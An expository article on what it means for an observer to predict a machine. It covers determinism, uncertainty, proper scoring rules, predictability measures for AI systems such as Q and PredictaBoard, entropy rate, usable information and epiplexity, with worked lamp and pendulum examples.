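# The predictability of machines: how well an observer can forecast what a machine will do

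## What does it mean to say that an observer can predict a machine?

The predictability of a machine is the extent to which some observer can forecast what the machine will do. The observer may be a person, a team, a computer program or even the machine itself. Predictability depends on the observer's knowledge, tools and time, and on what the observer wants to forecast, although people ordinarily speak of it as a property of the machine alone, like its weight. For example, a cook who puts a kettle on knows that it will boil within five minutes, but not at which second it will boil or where the first bubble will form.

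To be useful, a claim about predictability must therefore specify five things: the machine, the observer, the aspect of behaviour being forecast, the forecast horizon (how far ahead the forecast reaches) and the precision required. Changing any one of these can reverse the conclusion, often while the machine stays the same.

Michalke (2022), in *Prediction and Predictability*, a survey of what various sciences know about forecasting, defines a prediction as "a statement on a future event, based on past experience". It must do better than chance and rest on reasoning that other people can check, so a lucky guess does not qualify. Michalke adds that prediction requires some underlying regularity, though not strict determinism, and that every prediction is fundamentally a statement of probability.

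### A machine as two rules

To see what a forecaster needs, it helps to write the machine down. Suppose that it moves in steps, one a second, say. Two rules then describe it completely:

next state = *f*(state, input)

output = *g*(state, input)

The state is whatever the machine carries inside it from its past that affects what it does next, such as the position of a gear or the contents of a memory chip. The input is anything from outside that affects the machine, whether or not the observer notices it, and the environment is the surroundings that supply these inputs. A machine is deterministic if *f* and *g* each give exactly one result for every pair of state and input. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey of how computer scientists represent time, uses the word the same way and concludes that, for a given sequence of inputs, the starting state determines everything the machine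 will do. If chance is involved, the rules give several possible results, each with a probability.

Turing (1950) described a simple machine of this kind. A wheel makes a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. The wheel's position is the state, the lever is the input and the lamp is the output. A table with six entries, for three positions with the lever on or off, defines *f* completely.

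To predict what a machine will do next, an observer may need to know its input as well as its rules and current state. The British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) illustrated this in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a founding textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. One of his machines has four states, *a* to *d*, and a switch with three positions. From state *a* it goes to *c* with the switch in position 1, to *b* in position 2 and to *d* in position 3. An observer who has the full table and knows the machine is in state *a* still cannot predict the next state without knowing the switch position. Ashby warned that a living thing has far more inputs than a machine with a switch or a pair of terminals, since its inputs include every condition whose change directly affects it. A machine that works outdoors is similarly affected by many conditions.

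An observer may not know the two rules, may know the rules but not the machine's present state, or may know both but not the coming inputs. Ignorance of the rules or the state concerns the inside of the machine and is called opacity. The term covers both an observer who cannot look inside the machine and one who has the complete wiring diagram but cannot work through it in time. Turing described the second problem when he said that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to decide what to expect, or had done it in a hurry. Ignorance of the coming inputs concerns the environment, so an observer cannot remedy it by examining the machine more closely.

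### The lamp and the passer-by

A lamp in a public square has a button and a hidden counter. Each press moves the counter on by one, from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0, and the lamp flashes at every third press. In any given second, *x* is 1 if somebody presses the button and 0 if nobody does. The counter's next value is then (counter + *x*) mod 3, the remainder after dividing counter + *x* by 3, and the lamp flashes when the counter is at 2 and *x* = 1. A passer-by presses the button with a probability of one half in each second.

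Suppose two people who know these rules try to predict whether the lamp will flash in the next second. The electrician who looks after it can see that the counter is at 2, so she knows that a press will make the lamp flash. She doesn't know whether a press is coming, so she puts the chance of a flash at one half. A passer-by has just decided to press, but he can't see the counter. Its three possible readings are equally likely, so he puts the chance at one third. If they shared what they know, both would be certain that the lamp will flash.

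| What the observer knows besides the rules | Chance of a flash in the next second |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/6 |
| The counter stands at 2 | 1/2 |
| The counter stands at 0 or 1 | 0 |
| A press is coming | 1/3 |
| The counter stands at 2 and a press is coming | 1 |

Time helps the passer-by but not the electrician. The passer-by only has to wait for a flash, which shows that the counter has gone back to 0. From then on, he can work out from his own presses what each new one will do. The electrician may watch for a year and still predict what the next press will do no better than she did on the first evening.

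Whether an observer can predict the lamp also depends on the other terms of the definition. If someone rewires the lamp to flash at every press, the passer-by can forecast it without seeing the counter. If the machine is unchanged but the electrician is asked whether the lamp will flash at some point in the next ten seconds, she can forecast much better than before. With the counter at 2, one press is enough, and the chance of ten seconds without a press is 1 in 1,024, so she can say yes and be right 99.9% of the time. With the counter at 0, she can be certain that the lamp will stay dark for the first two seconds, because it needs three presses to flash, but there is a one in eight chance that it will flash in the third.

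The precision of a forecast matters as much. In an hour there should be about 1,800 presses and so about 600 flashes. A forecast of exactly 600 will come true roughly one time in 25, and a forecast of 600 give or take 20 about nineteen times in twenty. Forecasts also do not always get worse with distance. The electrician cannot say whether the lamp will flash in a particular second an hour from now, but she can forecast the total for the hour to within a few per cent.

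Much of the skill is in choosing which aspect to predict. Ashby gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 stars. A beginner who asks what the cluster will do means the path of every star, and the answer would fill volumes of numerical tables that nobody wants to read. The question that matters is usually something like whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc, and mathematicians can answer that without tracing each star.

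### Ashby's pendulum

The lamp's state was given in advance. An observer of a physical object has to decide what its state consists of, and Ashby used a pendulum 40 cm long to show how this can go wrong. The experimenter draws it 30° to one side, releases it and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and then −24°, on the far side, so 10° seems to lead to −24°. To check this, the experimenter draws the pendulum aside to 10°, releases it, and a quarter of a second later finds it at +3°. The same state has had two different successors, so the pendulum has no rule *f* when its state is taken to be its angle alone.

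Ashby's remedy is to redefine the system. Adding the mass of the bob to the record does not help, since the mass is the same in both runs. Adding the angular velocity does. In the first run the bob sweeps through 10° at about 140 degrees a second, whereas in the check it starts from rest. For small swings of a pendulum of this length, elementary mechanics gives, a quarter of a second later,

next angle ≈ 0.33 × angle + 0.19 × angular velocity,

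where the velocity is negative if the bob is moving towards the far side. From rest at 10° this comes to 3.3°. From 10° at −140 degrees a second it comes to 3.3 − 26.6, or about −23°, within a degree of Ashby's reading. A companion formula gives the next velocity, and the pair of numbers then has a single successor every time.

The pendulum stayed the same while the observer's list of variables changed. Ashby concluded that nobody can define a system by pointing at an object, because every object has infinitely many variables. His pendulum, for example, has a temperature, a crystalline structure and some bacterial contamination. In his sense, a system is a list of variables that an observer chooses, and the experimenter's most common task is to vary the list until each state has one successor. The missing variable may be as minor as a loose screw, or finding it may be a major discovery. The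 response of rats to their diets seemed to follow no law until the biochemist Gowland Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins.

The pendulum example gives us good reason to look for a missing variable before blaming chance, but it does not prove that we will always find one. Ashby asserted that every determinate system has a single-valued rule, but he acknowledged that this is because scientists refuse to study systems without one. "It is we who decide, ultimately, what we will accept as 'machine-like'", he wrote.

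An observer can also include a probability in the list of variables. In Ashby's example of a roulette wheel, an observer who takes "the colour of the next throw" as the variable almost certainly cannot predict it, but one who takes "the probability that the next throw is red" may well be able to, because that variable stays at about one half. This prediction is all a casino's accountant needs, but it doesn't help a gambler.

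The choice of list also determines where the machine stops and its environment begins. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe an AI agent as a machine with a state. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans, calls on software tools and acts on the results. For an agent that handles refund disputes, they count the order database, the clock and the queue of customers as part of the state. A tester who studied the agent alone would treat all three as inputs. Either description can work, but an observer has to choose one before asking whether a surprise came from inside the machine.

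### Determinism is a separate question

A deterministic machine has one possible future for each starting state and sequence of inputs, but an observer may not be able to work out what that future is. People have long confused determinism with predictability. The classic text is a passage that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the early nineteenth century. He imagined an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that is powerful enough to analyse all this information. Nothing would be uncertain to such an intellect, and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

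Laplace's intellect knows the rules (the forces of nature) and the state of the universe, and it has all the calculating power it needs. It does not have to foresee any inputs, because nothing lies outside the universe to supply them. Anything smaller than the universe can receive inputs from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of a woman who goes out at night, notices a bright star and decides to stay out longer. The state of the whole solar system a month earlier did not fix her decision, because the starlight had not yet reached it.

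The philosopher Karl Popper defined determinism by prediction, requiring that any future state of a closed physical system be predictable. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) contrasts this with Bertrand Russell's definition, which requires only a functional relation between earlier data and the later state and doesn't mention a forecaster. Russell's definition is better, for a reason the physicist Bricmont gives in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?*. If a perfectly regular clock is locked in a drawer, people who cannot get at its state cannot predict it, but it would be strange to say that locking the drawer made the clock less deterministic. Laplace would probably have agreed. Bricmont points out that Laplace described an intellect that could predict everything in a book about probability, and added that humans would always remain infinitely distant from it.

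Parts of a world without determinism could also be highly predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for finite agents, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". That is slightly too strong for machines. An observer who has the rules, the state, the inputs and enough time can forecast a deterministic machine exactly, but can give only probabilities for one that involves chance. Whether a machine is deterministic therefore affects what an observer could predict with complete knowledge, but not how close anyone can get to that. Turing thought prediction was closer to being practical for machines that jump between distinct states than for Laplace's universe, because small errors about the state do not grow in them as they do in chaotic systems. He also noted that the computer then working at Manchester had about 2<sup>165,000</sup>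 possible states, compared with three for the wheel he used as an example.

Writers disagree about what sort of thing can be deterministic. For Bricmont, determinism concerns how nature behaves. The computer scientist Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, holds that only models can be deterministic, never physical systems, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines the inputs, the behaviour and the observer. Lee's usage is more useful for forecasting machines because two models of the same machine can differ in whether they are deterministic. A model of Ashby's pendulum that includes both angle and velocity is deterministic, but a model of the same pendulum that includes only angle is not.

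*The Epistemology of Nondeterminism* (2018) defines determinism by what an observer can know. It calls a process deterministic if everything one could learn about the system after the process has run is something one could also have determined beforehand. Facts that the observer can never learn therefore do not count against determinism. For example, part of a computer's state might record the temperature of an internal component, and the user might have no way to read it. The user cannot predict the full state after a program runs, but cannot find it out afterwards either, so this ignorance does not make the program nondeterministic.

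### Reliability and explanation

Predictability is different from reliability, which is whether a machine does what people want. A clock that loses exactly ten minutes a day is a bad clock, but anyone who knows this can predict exactly what it will show. Turing imagined a machine that only types "0 = 1" over and over, so its output is always wrong but completely predictable. A working roulette wheel is reliable but unpredictable, because it does its job only if no gambler can foresee where the ball will land.

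A good explanation after the event does not show that anyone could have forecast it. Once the lamp has flashed, the electrician can explain it completely by saying that the counter stood at 2 and the passer-by pressed. A second earlier, she understood the mechanism just as well but could offer no better than even odds, because the passer-by had not yet pressed. It is also possible to forecast without an explanation. Someone on a nearby bench who has noticed that the lamp flashes on every third press can predict the effect of the next press without suspecting that there is a counter. Michalke similarly points out that a single outcome does not show whether a prediction was sound, since a prediction states a probability.

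### Two kinds of uncertainty

The passer-by and the electrician were both unsure about the lamp, but in different ways. The passer-by's uncertainty about the counter was epistemic, meaning that more knowledge or observation would remove it. The electrician's uncertainty was aleatory (from the Latin for a dice player), meaning that it came from chance in the process as she described it. She described the presses as random, with a probability of one half, so under that description nothing she could observe about the lamp would tell her more about them.

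An observer can divide the uncertainty exactly by using variance, a standard measure of spread. A yes-or-no event with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*). For an observer who knows only the rules, the chance of a flash is 1/6, so the variance is 5/36. The counter stands at 2 one time in three. An observer who could read it would then face a variance of 1/4 and would have no uncertainty the rest of the time, so the average variance would be 1/12, or 3/36. Of the original 5/36, then, 2/36 is epistemic and comes from not knowing the counter, and 3/36 is aleatory and comes from the presses. The observer can therefore calculate, before opening the casing, how much reading the counter would reduce the uncertainty on average.

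The qualification "as far as the observer's description goes" is needed because a better description can move uncertainty from one side to the other. The passer-by has made up his mind, so he sees no chance in his next press. Michalke traces to Aristotle the idea that chance is the crossing of two independent lines of development, as when someone runs into an old acquaintance. The lamp fits this idea well. The counter follows its rule, the passer-by follows his inclination, and the flash is random only to someone who can follow just one of them. Observation seldom shows whether there is any deeper chance. Turing remarked that watching a machine does not normally reveal whether it contains a random element, since a machine that based its choices on the digits of π would look much the same. Bricmont argues more generally that ignorance alone is never evidence of indeterminism.

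A language model, for example, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then usually draws one using a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output only looks random. The draw is a matter of chance to the user, but Hydari and Iqbal show that it is deterministic for someone who fixes the generator's internal state, the model, the text it receives, the procedure for choosing tokens and the numerical environment.

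The same prompt can produce different texts even when the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round off as they add, so a sum depends very slightly on the order of its terms, and that order varies with how many requests the computer is processing together as a batch. When two tokens score almost equally, this small difference can change which one is chosen. The AI company Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times on standard software and got 80 different answers, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary of its work. The answers depended partly on other people's requests, which no single user could see. The system is deterministic for an observer who counts the whole batch as the input. When the engineers rewrote the calculations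 so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 runs gave the same answer, but the software ran more slowly, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test.

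## How can predictability be measured?

A single outcome does not show whether a forecast was sound. Measuring predictability therefore requires a way to score stated probabilities over many outcomes, and then finding the best average score that a given observer could reach.

### Grading a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability against what happened. For an event that either happens or does not, the usual choice is the Brier score:

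Brier score = (*q* − *v*)²

Here *q* is the stated probability, and *v* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who gives a probability of one half scores 0.25 either way.

Even the best forecaster cannot always get down to 0. Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. An observer who knows this and says 0.7 every time scores 0.09 on each head and 0.49 on each tail, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. No other forecast does better. If the true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

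*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part comes from chance and is 0.21 for the coin. The second part comes from stating the wrong probability and is zero when *q* equals *p*.

This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) defines a rule as proper if forecasting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss, and as strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the score were the distance between *q* and *v*, without squaring, the observer of the coin would average 0.42 by honestly saying 0.7, but only 0.30 by claiming to be certain of heads.

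The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, or log score, which is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit for an outcome given a probability of one half, 2 bits for one given one quarter, and infinite for one the forecaster had ruled out. For the coin, the best expected log score is about 0.88 bits.

### The best predictor within a budget

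Zhou and colleagues use scoring rules to define the unpredictability of an AI system, which they write as Q. It is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a given family can reach:

Q(*p*, *E*, *F<sub>b</sub>*) = minimum, over all *p̂* in *F<sub>b</sub>*, of the average of *S*(*p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)

| Symbol | Meaning | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| *i*, *s*, *u* | The task, the system and the user | A journey, the car and its passenger |
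| *E* | How often each combination of these occurs | The mix of journeys that people ask for |
| *V* | The "validity" of the result, meaning how good it is | 1 for a safe arrival, 0 otherwise |
| *p* | The true probability of each value of *V*, given *i*, *s* and *u* | The chance that this car completes this journey |
| *v* | The value that actually occurs | Whether the car arrived |
| *p̂* | A predictor's estimate of *p* | A forecast made before setting off |
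| *S* | A proper scoring rule | The Brier score |
| *F<sub>b</sub>* | The family of predictors that cost no more than budget *b* | All formulas of one type that use at most *b* facts about the journey |

The average is taken over the tasks, systems and users from *E* and over the outcomes that *p* produces. The budget can limit computing power, memory, time, data or the number of adjustable parameters. *F<sub>b</sub>* therefore represents the observer, with stated knowledge, tools and time.

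The preprint of the same paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), starts from a more general formula that takes account of time:

Q(*p*, ℋ<sub>*t*</sub>, *F<sub>b</sub>*) = minimum, over all *p̂* in *F<sub>b</sub>*, of the average of *S*(*p̂*(*V*<sub>*t*+*h*</sub> | *H*<sub>≤*t*</sub>), *v*)

Here *t* is the present moment and *h* is the forecast horizon, so *V*<sub>*t*+*h*</sub> is the validity of a result *h* steps ahead. The history *H*<sub>≤*t*</sub> consists of the tasks, systems and users up to the present, along with past outputs and how good they were. ℋ<sub>*t*</sub> is the distribution of such histories. As before, *v* is the value that occurs, and the other symbols keep their meaning. If the machine has no memory, the mix of tasks stays the same and *h* is 0, the general formula reduces to the simpler one.

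Q describes the best predictor in the family, so an observer who has the budget but has not found that predictor will do worse than Q. Q is also an average, so rare surprises barely affect it. If a machine fails once in 10,000 uses and nobody can foresee the failures, its Brier-based Q is about 0.0001.

### Scoring the lamp

The same method works for any aspect of behaviour, including whether the lamp in the square will flash in the next second. Four observers have just arrived and know the rules, but have not yet seen the lamp flash.

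The first observer knows neither the counter nor the presses, so the best forecast is 1/6. Its expected Brier score is 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36, the same as the variance calculated earlier.

The second observer knows whether a press is coming but not the counter's value. In half of all seconds there is no press, so this observer rules out a flash and scores 0. In the other half, the chance of a flash is 1/3 and the expected score is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so the average score over all seconds is 1/9.

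The third observer can read the counter but cannot foresee presses, so the expected score is the average variance calculated earlier, 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The fourth observer knows both the counter's reading and the coming presses, and always scores 0.

| What the observer knows besides the rules | Best expected Brier score | Share of the first observer's loss removed | Best expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
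| Neither | 5/36 | 0% | 0.65 bits |
| Whether a press is coming | 1/9 (4/36) | 20% | 0.46 bits |
| Where the counter stands | 1/12 (3/36) | 40% | 0.33 bits |
| Both | 0 | 100% | 0 bits |

Counting correct guesses would have hidden most of this. The first observer can be right five times in six by always guessing "no flash". The second and third can do no better, because what they know changes how sure they should be but never makes a flash more likely than not.

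The table also shows that the two kinds of knowledge together reduce the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Knowing the presses removes 1/36 of the loss and knowing the counter removes 2/36, but knowing both removes 5/36. Reading the counter therefore reduces the loss by 2/36 for someone who cannot foresee the presses and by 4/36 for someone who can. As a result, nobody can divide the lamp's unpredictability into a fixed part due to its hidden workings and a fixed part due to its surroundings.

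### Six cars and the choice of what to forecast

Zhou and colleagues illustrate their definition with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. All six have an expected success rate of 62.5%, but they succeed in different conditions of fog and road curvature. An observer who knows only the success rate can do no better than a Brier score of about 0.23 (0.625 × 0.375) on any of them.

An observer can easily forecast car A from the windingness of the road alone, using a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability. Car B is just as easy to forecast from fog alone, while cars C and D require both features. Cars E and F are hard to forecast this way even with both. A more complicated formula might find a pattern in their failures, or there may be none in these two features. A passenger deciding whether to get in would find car A much more useful than car E, although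 their average performance is the same.

In this example the observer forecasts whether the car will arrive safely, not each action it takes on the way. Zhou and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that nobody can forecast every action over a whole journey, since the actions depend on other vehicles and pedestrians, and that no passenger needs such a forecast. They add that people use some AI systems because they cannot foresee the output, as when they ask for an illustration or a speech. An observer can often still forecast whether the output will be good enough.

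A program's success can, however, be harder to forecast than its output. Zhou and colleagues describe a program that should sort consumer complaints among five departments but sends every complaint to the fourth, which is the right one 15% of the time. Anyone can predict the program's output, but to predict when it will be right, an observer has to work out which complaints belong to the fourth department, which is part of the problem the program was supposed to solve. Zhou and colleagues say such predictions can be at most 70% accurate, assuming that chance accounts for the other 30%. This limit is too low by their own definition, because an observer who always predicts failure is right 85% of the time.

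### The machine that always fails

A car that crashes on every journey is perfectly predictable, like Turing's machine that only types "0 = 1". The constant forecast "it will crash" is always correct, so Q is 0 for any family that includes that forecast. Q is also 0 for a car that never crashes, so a buyer who chose machines by Q alone might end up with a useless one. Zhou and colleagues recommend weighing Q against expected success.

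One way to do this is to look for the conditions in which an observer can count on success, which they call the validity envelope. It is the largest part of *E* that meets two requirements:

- expected validity, according to the predictor *p̂*, is at least *ω*
- the predictor's expected loss is at most *σ*

The first requirement is good results, and the second is accurate forecasts of those results. A machine that often fails can still be useful if its owner knows where its envelope ends. For example, if car A does well on fairly straight roads, its envelope consists of journeys on such roads, and its owner can take the train to the mountains. The car that always crashes has an empty envelope, because an accurate predictor would identify no conditions in which it does well.

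*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a benchmark for language models. It pairs each model with an assessor, a program that estimates, without seeing the model's answer, the chance that it is correct. The user rejects every question whose estimate falls below a chosen threshold. The "predictably valid region" is the largest share of questions that the user can keep while the model's error rate on them stays below a set limit, such as 5%.

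In one illustration, a system answers 66% of questions correctly and its assessor has a Brier score of 0.132. A second system answers only 50% correctly, but its assessor has a Brier score of 0.029. The second pair has the larger valid region at strict error limits, because its assessor is much better at separating the questions the system will answer correctly from the rest.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also warn against comparing raw Brier scores between models with different success rates. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are random. A constant forecast of 0.99 then scores 0.0099, which looks better than 0.029, but it doesn't help predict any particular error. The third column of the lamp table avoids this problem by comparing each score with the score of someone who knows only the overall rate. By that standard, the constant forecast removes none of the loss, while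 the assessor with 0.029 removes 88% of it. Pacchiardi and colleagues include a different formula for the same purpose, which also gives 0 to someone who knows only the average and 1 to a perfect assessor.

### Entropy rate

Q measures how well someone can forecast one chosen outcome. For a machine that runs continuously and produces a long sequence of outputs, information theory has a measure of how predictable the whole sequence is.

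Shannon's entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. It is also the best expected log score, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes. The entropy rate, *h*, is the average uncertainty about the next symbol in a sequence for an observer who has seen an ever longer run of earlier ones:

*h* = limit, as *L* grows, of the entropy of symbol *L* given the previous *L* − 1 symbols

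Suppose a neighbour across the square can see the lamp flash but cannot see the button or the counter. If she ignores the past, she faces 0.65 bits of uncertainty every second, like the first observer in the table. If she remembers when the lamp last flashed, she can rule out another flash in the two seconds after that flash and adjust her estimate from then on. Flashes come every six seconds on average, and the length of each gap has an entropy of about 3.12 bits, so remembering lowers her uncertainty to an entropy rate of 3.12 / 6, or about 0.52 bits a second. She would have to see the counter to lower it to 0.33.

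The difference between 0.65 and 0.52 illustrates the main result of Crutchfield and Feldman, in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*: structure that an observer misses appears to that observer as randomness. They give an exact formula for one case. Suppose an observer records the entropy of blocks of *L* symbols and divides by *L* to estimate the entropy rate. Once the blocks are long enough to reveal the machine's internal state, the estimate is too high by

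*E<sub>x</sub>* / *L*

where *E<sub>x</sub>* is the "excess entropy", the amount of information that the past of the sequence carries about its future.

One of their examples repeats the block 1010111011101110 for ever. The sequence is perfectly predictable once the observer knows the position in the block, so *h* is 0. Finding the position among 16 takes log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits, which is the excess entropy. An observer who divides the entropy of 16-symbol blocks by 16 gets 4/16 = 0.25 bits per symbol, even though *h* is 0. An observer who only counts ones finds 11 in every 16 symbols and gets 0.90 bits per symbol, so the sequence looks about as random as the coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

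Observers can also overestimate a machine's predictability. Crutchfield and Feldman show that observers who wrongly assume they already know the machine's state underestimate its entropy rate. They compare this to overfitting, where a modeller reads a pattern into data that do not contain it.

The entropy rate doesn't measure how hard it is to reach the best forecast. Crutchfield and Feldman compare two sources that each have an entropy rate of 2/3 of a bit per symbol. The first produces 0 and 1 with equal probability, except that it always produces a 1 after a 0. An observer only has to remember the last symbol. The second produces two random symbols and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. To forecast it, the observer must first work out where each group of three begins, and some doubt remains even after many symbols. The second source has an excess entropy of 2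 bits, compared with 0.25 for the first.

### Usable information

Entropy is a measure for an observer with unlimited computing power. Real observers may hold a clue that they cannot use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore measure what a clue *X* is worth to an observer who can use only a certain family of models to forecast *Y*:

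usable information from *X* about *Y* = best expected log score without *X* − best expected log score with *X*

In Zhou and colleagues' terms, this is the fall in Q, measured with the log score, when the observer receives *X*. The counter's reading is worth 0.65 − 0.33 = 0.32 bits to an observer who cannot predict presses.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted coded message. By Shannon's measure, it contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decode it. In practice, a reader without the key can learn almost nothing from it.

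For example, suppose the lamp has a meter that shows the total number of presses since it was installed, now 48,218. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the counter stands at 2. An observer who can divide by 3 gets the full 0.32 bits from the meter. One who can only look at the last digit gets no information, since over a long run each digit appears equally often with each remainder. If someone sticks a note under the meter saying "remainder 2", the second observer can forecast as well as the first. In Shannon's theory, processing a clue can never add to the information it contains, but here arithmetic has created usable information. Xu and colleagues argue that this is the right result for observers with limited computing power.

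The family must always let the observer ignore a clue, so on average a clue never makes the forecast worse. It can still mislead in a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. Suppose the counter stands at 2 but nobody presses the button. An observer who had not read the counter would give darkness a probability of 5/6 and lose 0.26 bits. One who had read it would give darkness a probability of 1/2 and lose 1 bit. The clue was accurate, but reading it increased the loss by 0.74 bits.

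### Epiplexity

Usable information measures how much a clue helps an observer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much the observer has to learn about a machine to forecast it well. The measure is called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity".

They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit *T*, and choose the program *P* that minimises

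length of *P* in bits + expected log score of *P* on the data

Epiplexity is the length of the selected program. The program's expected log score is the "time-bounded entropy", the part of the data that remains random to an observer with that much time. A longer program is selected only if its better forecasts save more bits than its extra length adds.

A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity, because a very short program forecasts it perfectly. A series of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but low epiplexity, because a program that gives heads a probability of one half every time is also very short. The lamp is similar to the coin. A program only has to count to three and know how often people press, but whether someone will press in any given second is still uncertain.

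The time limit matters most for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short secret seed into a long output. If a generator turns a seed of *k* bits into *n* bits of output, the Shannon entropy of the output is only *k* bits, since the seed determines the output. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is close to *n* bits, and its epiplexity close to constant, for an observer restricted to polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data). To this observer, the output is almost pure noise, with almost nothing to learn. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

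An observer with limited time may also have more to learn than the machine's own rules contain. Finzi and colleagues discuss the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid switches on or off according to a simple rule about its neighbours. An observer with enough time need only run the rule, but one with less time does better by learning which shapes emerge and how they behave, such as the "gliders" that move across the grid. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point about simulated market crises. An observer who sees only the simulated prices may have to learn how crises spread, while one who has the simulator's code may have almost nothing left to learn.

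Epiplexity does not show how accurate forecasts will be, since it is low for both a predictable clock and an unpredictable coin toss. It is also difficult to measure because nobody can search through all possible programs. Finzi and colleagues instead train neural networks and estimate how much structure each one learns. Their simpler method adds up the gap between the network's loss and its final loss throughout training, but it rests on a heuristic argument. Their other method is more rigorous but harder to carry out. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a signal that takes little compute and could directly guide a network's training.

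### Is a measure relative to a family arbitrary?

All these measures except the entropy rate depend on the choice of a family of predictors or a time limit. A critic might object that the result then reflects this choice rather than the machine, because anyone can make a machine look predictable by choosing a strong family or unpredictable by choosing a weak one.

Allowing every possible predictor would make the measure independent of the observer, but it would then show whether a machine is deterministic rather than how well an observer can forecast it. Xu and colleagues show that usable information becomes Shannon's measure in this case, and Zhou and colleagues point out that Q becomes 0 for every deterministic system. A clock and a pseudorandom generator with a known seed length would therefore count as equally predictable, although almost anyone can forecast the clock and nobody without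 the seed can forecast the generator.

The family is also less open to manipulation than the objection suggests, because it describes an observer, and what a particular driver, inspector or program knows and can compute is a matter of fact. Once someone has stated the family, the scoring rule and the mix of conditions, Q has a single value. Adding predictors to a family can never make the best score worse, so a stronger observer never scores worse than a weaker one. Restricting the family also makes measurement easier. Shannon information is hard to estimate from samples of complex data, but Xu and colleagues prove that estimates of usable information become reliable as the sample grows, provided that the family is not too rich.

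The objection is stronger when someone ranks machines by predictability. Car A can be more predictable than car B to an observer who has a road map but no weather report. The order can reverse for an observer who has a weather report but no map, so there is no single correct ranking.

The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose an observer can forecast one machine with certainty six times in ten but has no idea the other four times, and can forecast a second machine with 90% confidence every time. The best expected Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.09, where lower is better, so the second machine ranks as more predictable. The log scores are 0.40 and 0.47 bits, which puts the first machine ahead. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* shows that almost any decision problem, with its own loss for each mistake, gives rise to a proper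 scoring rule and a matching form of entropy. An observer who knows what the forecasts are for can therefore derive the rule from the losses that result from acting on them.

The greater practical difficulty is that nobody knows the minimum in Zhou and colleagues' formula for a rich family of predictors. A predictor's score on enough new cases gives an upper bound on Q, within sampling error. If every predictor tried so far has failed, as with cars E and F, either no predictor in the family can forecast the machine or the observer has not yet tried one that can.

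## What can be learned about a machine from its inputs and outputs alone?

An observer who cannot open a machine can still act on it and record how it responds. Engineers use the term "black box" for a machine they know only through its inputs and outputs. *Frictions* (2023), a history of Ashby's experimental devices, traces the problem to a meeting at Princeton in January 1945, where Norbert Wiener, John von Neumann and others discussed two imaginary boxes captured from the Germans. The first had exploded when somebody opened it, so they had to work out what the second did without opening it. Wiener described the problem to Ashby in 1951, and Ashby's 1956 textbook contains a general procedure for solving it.

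### Ashby's procedure for a sealed box

Ashby imagined an experimenter studying a box that has just fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter decides which inputs to apply and which outputs to record, then varies the inputs and writes down the input and output at every step. Ashby called this record a protocol. If the experimenter knows nothing about the box, choosing the inputs by throwing a die is as good as any other method. Someone who has met similar boxes can often do better.

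In Ashby's example, the box has two inputs, α and β, and four outputs, *f*, *g*, *h* and *j*. A protocol of 17 steps contains 16 transitions, which the experimenter sorts by input and output:

| Input | Outputs seen after *f* | After *g* | After *h* | After *j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | *f*, *f*, *f* | *j* | *j*, *j*, *j* | *f*, *f* |
| β | *h*, *h*, *h* | none recorded | *h*, *h* | *f*, *f* |

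No cell contains two different letters. On this evidence the box is deterministic, and its present output and input are enough to forecast its next output. Ashby stressed that an experimenter can learn about a black box only by rearranging the protocol in ways like this.

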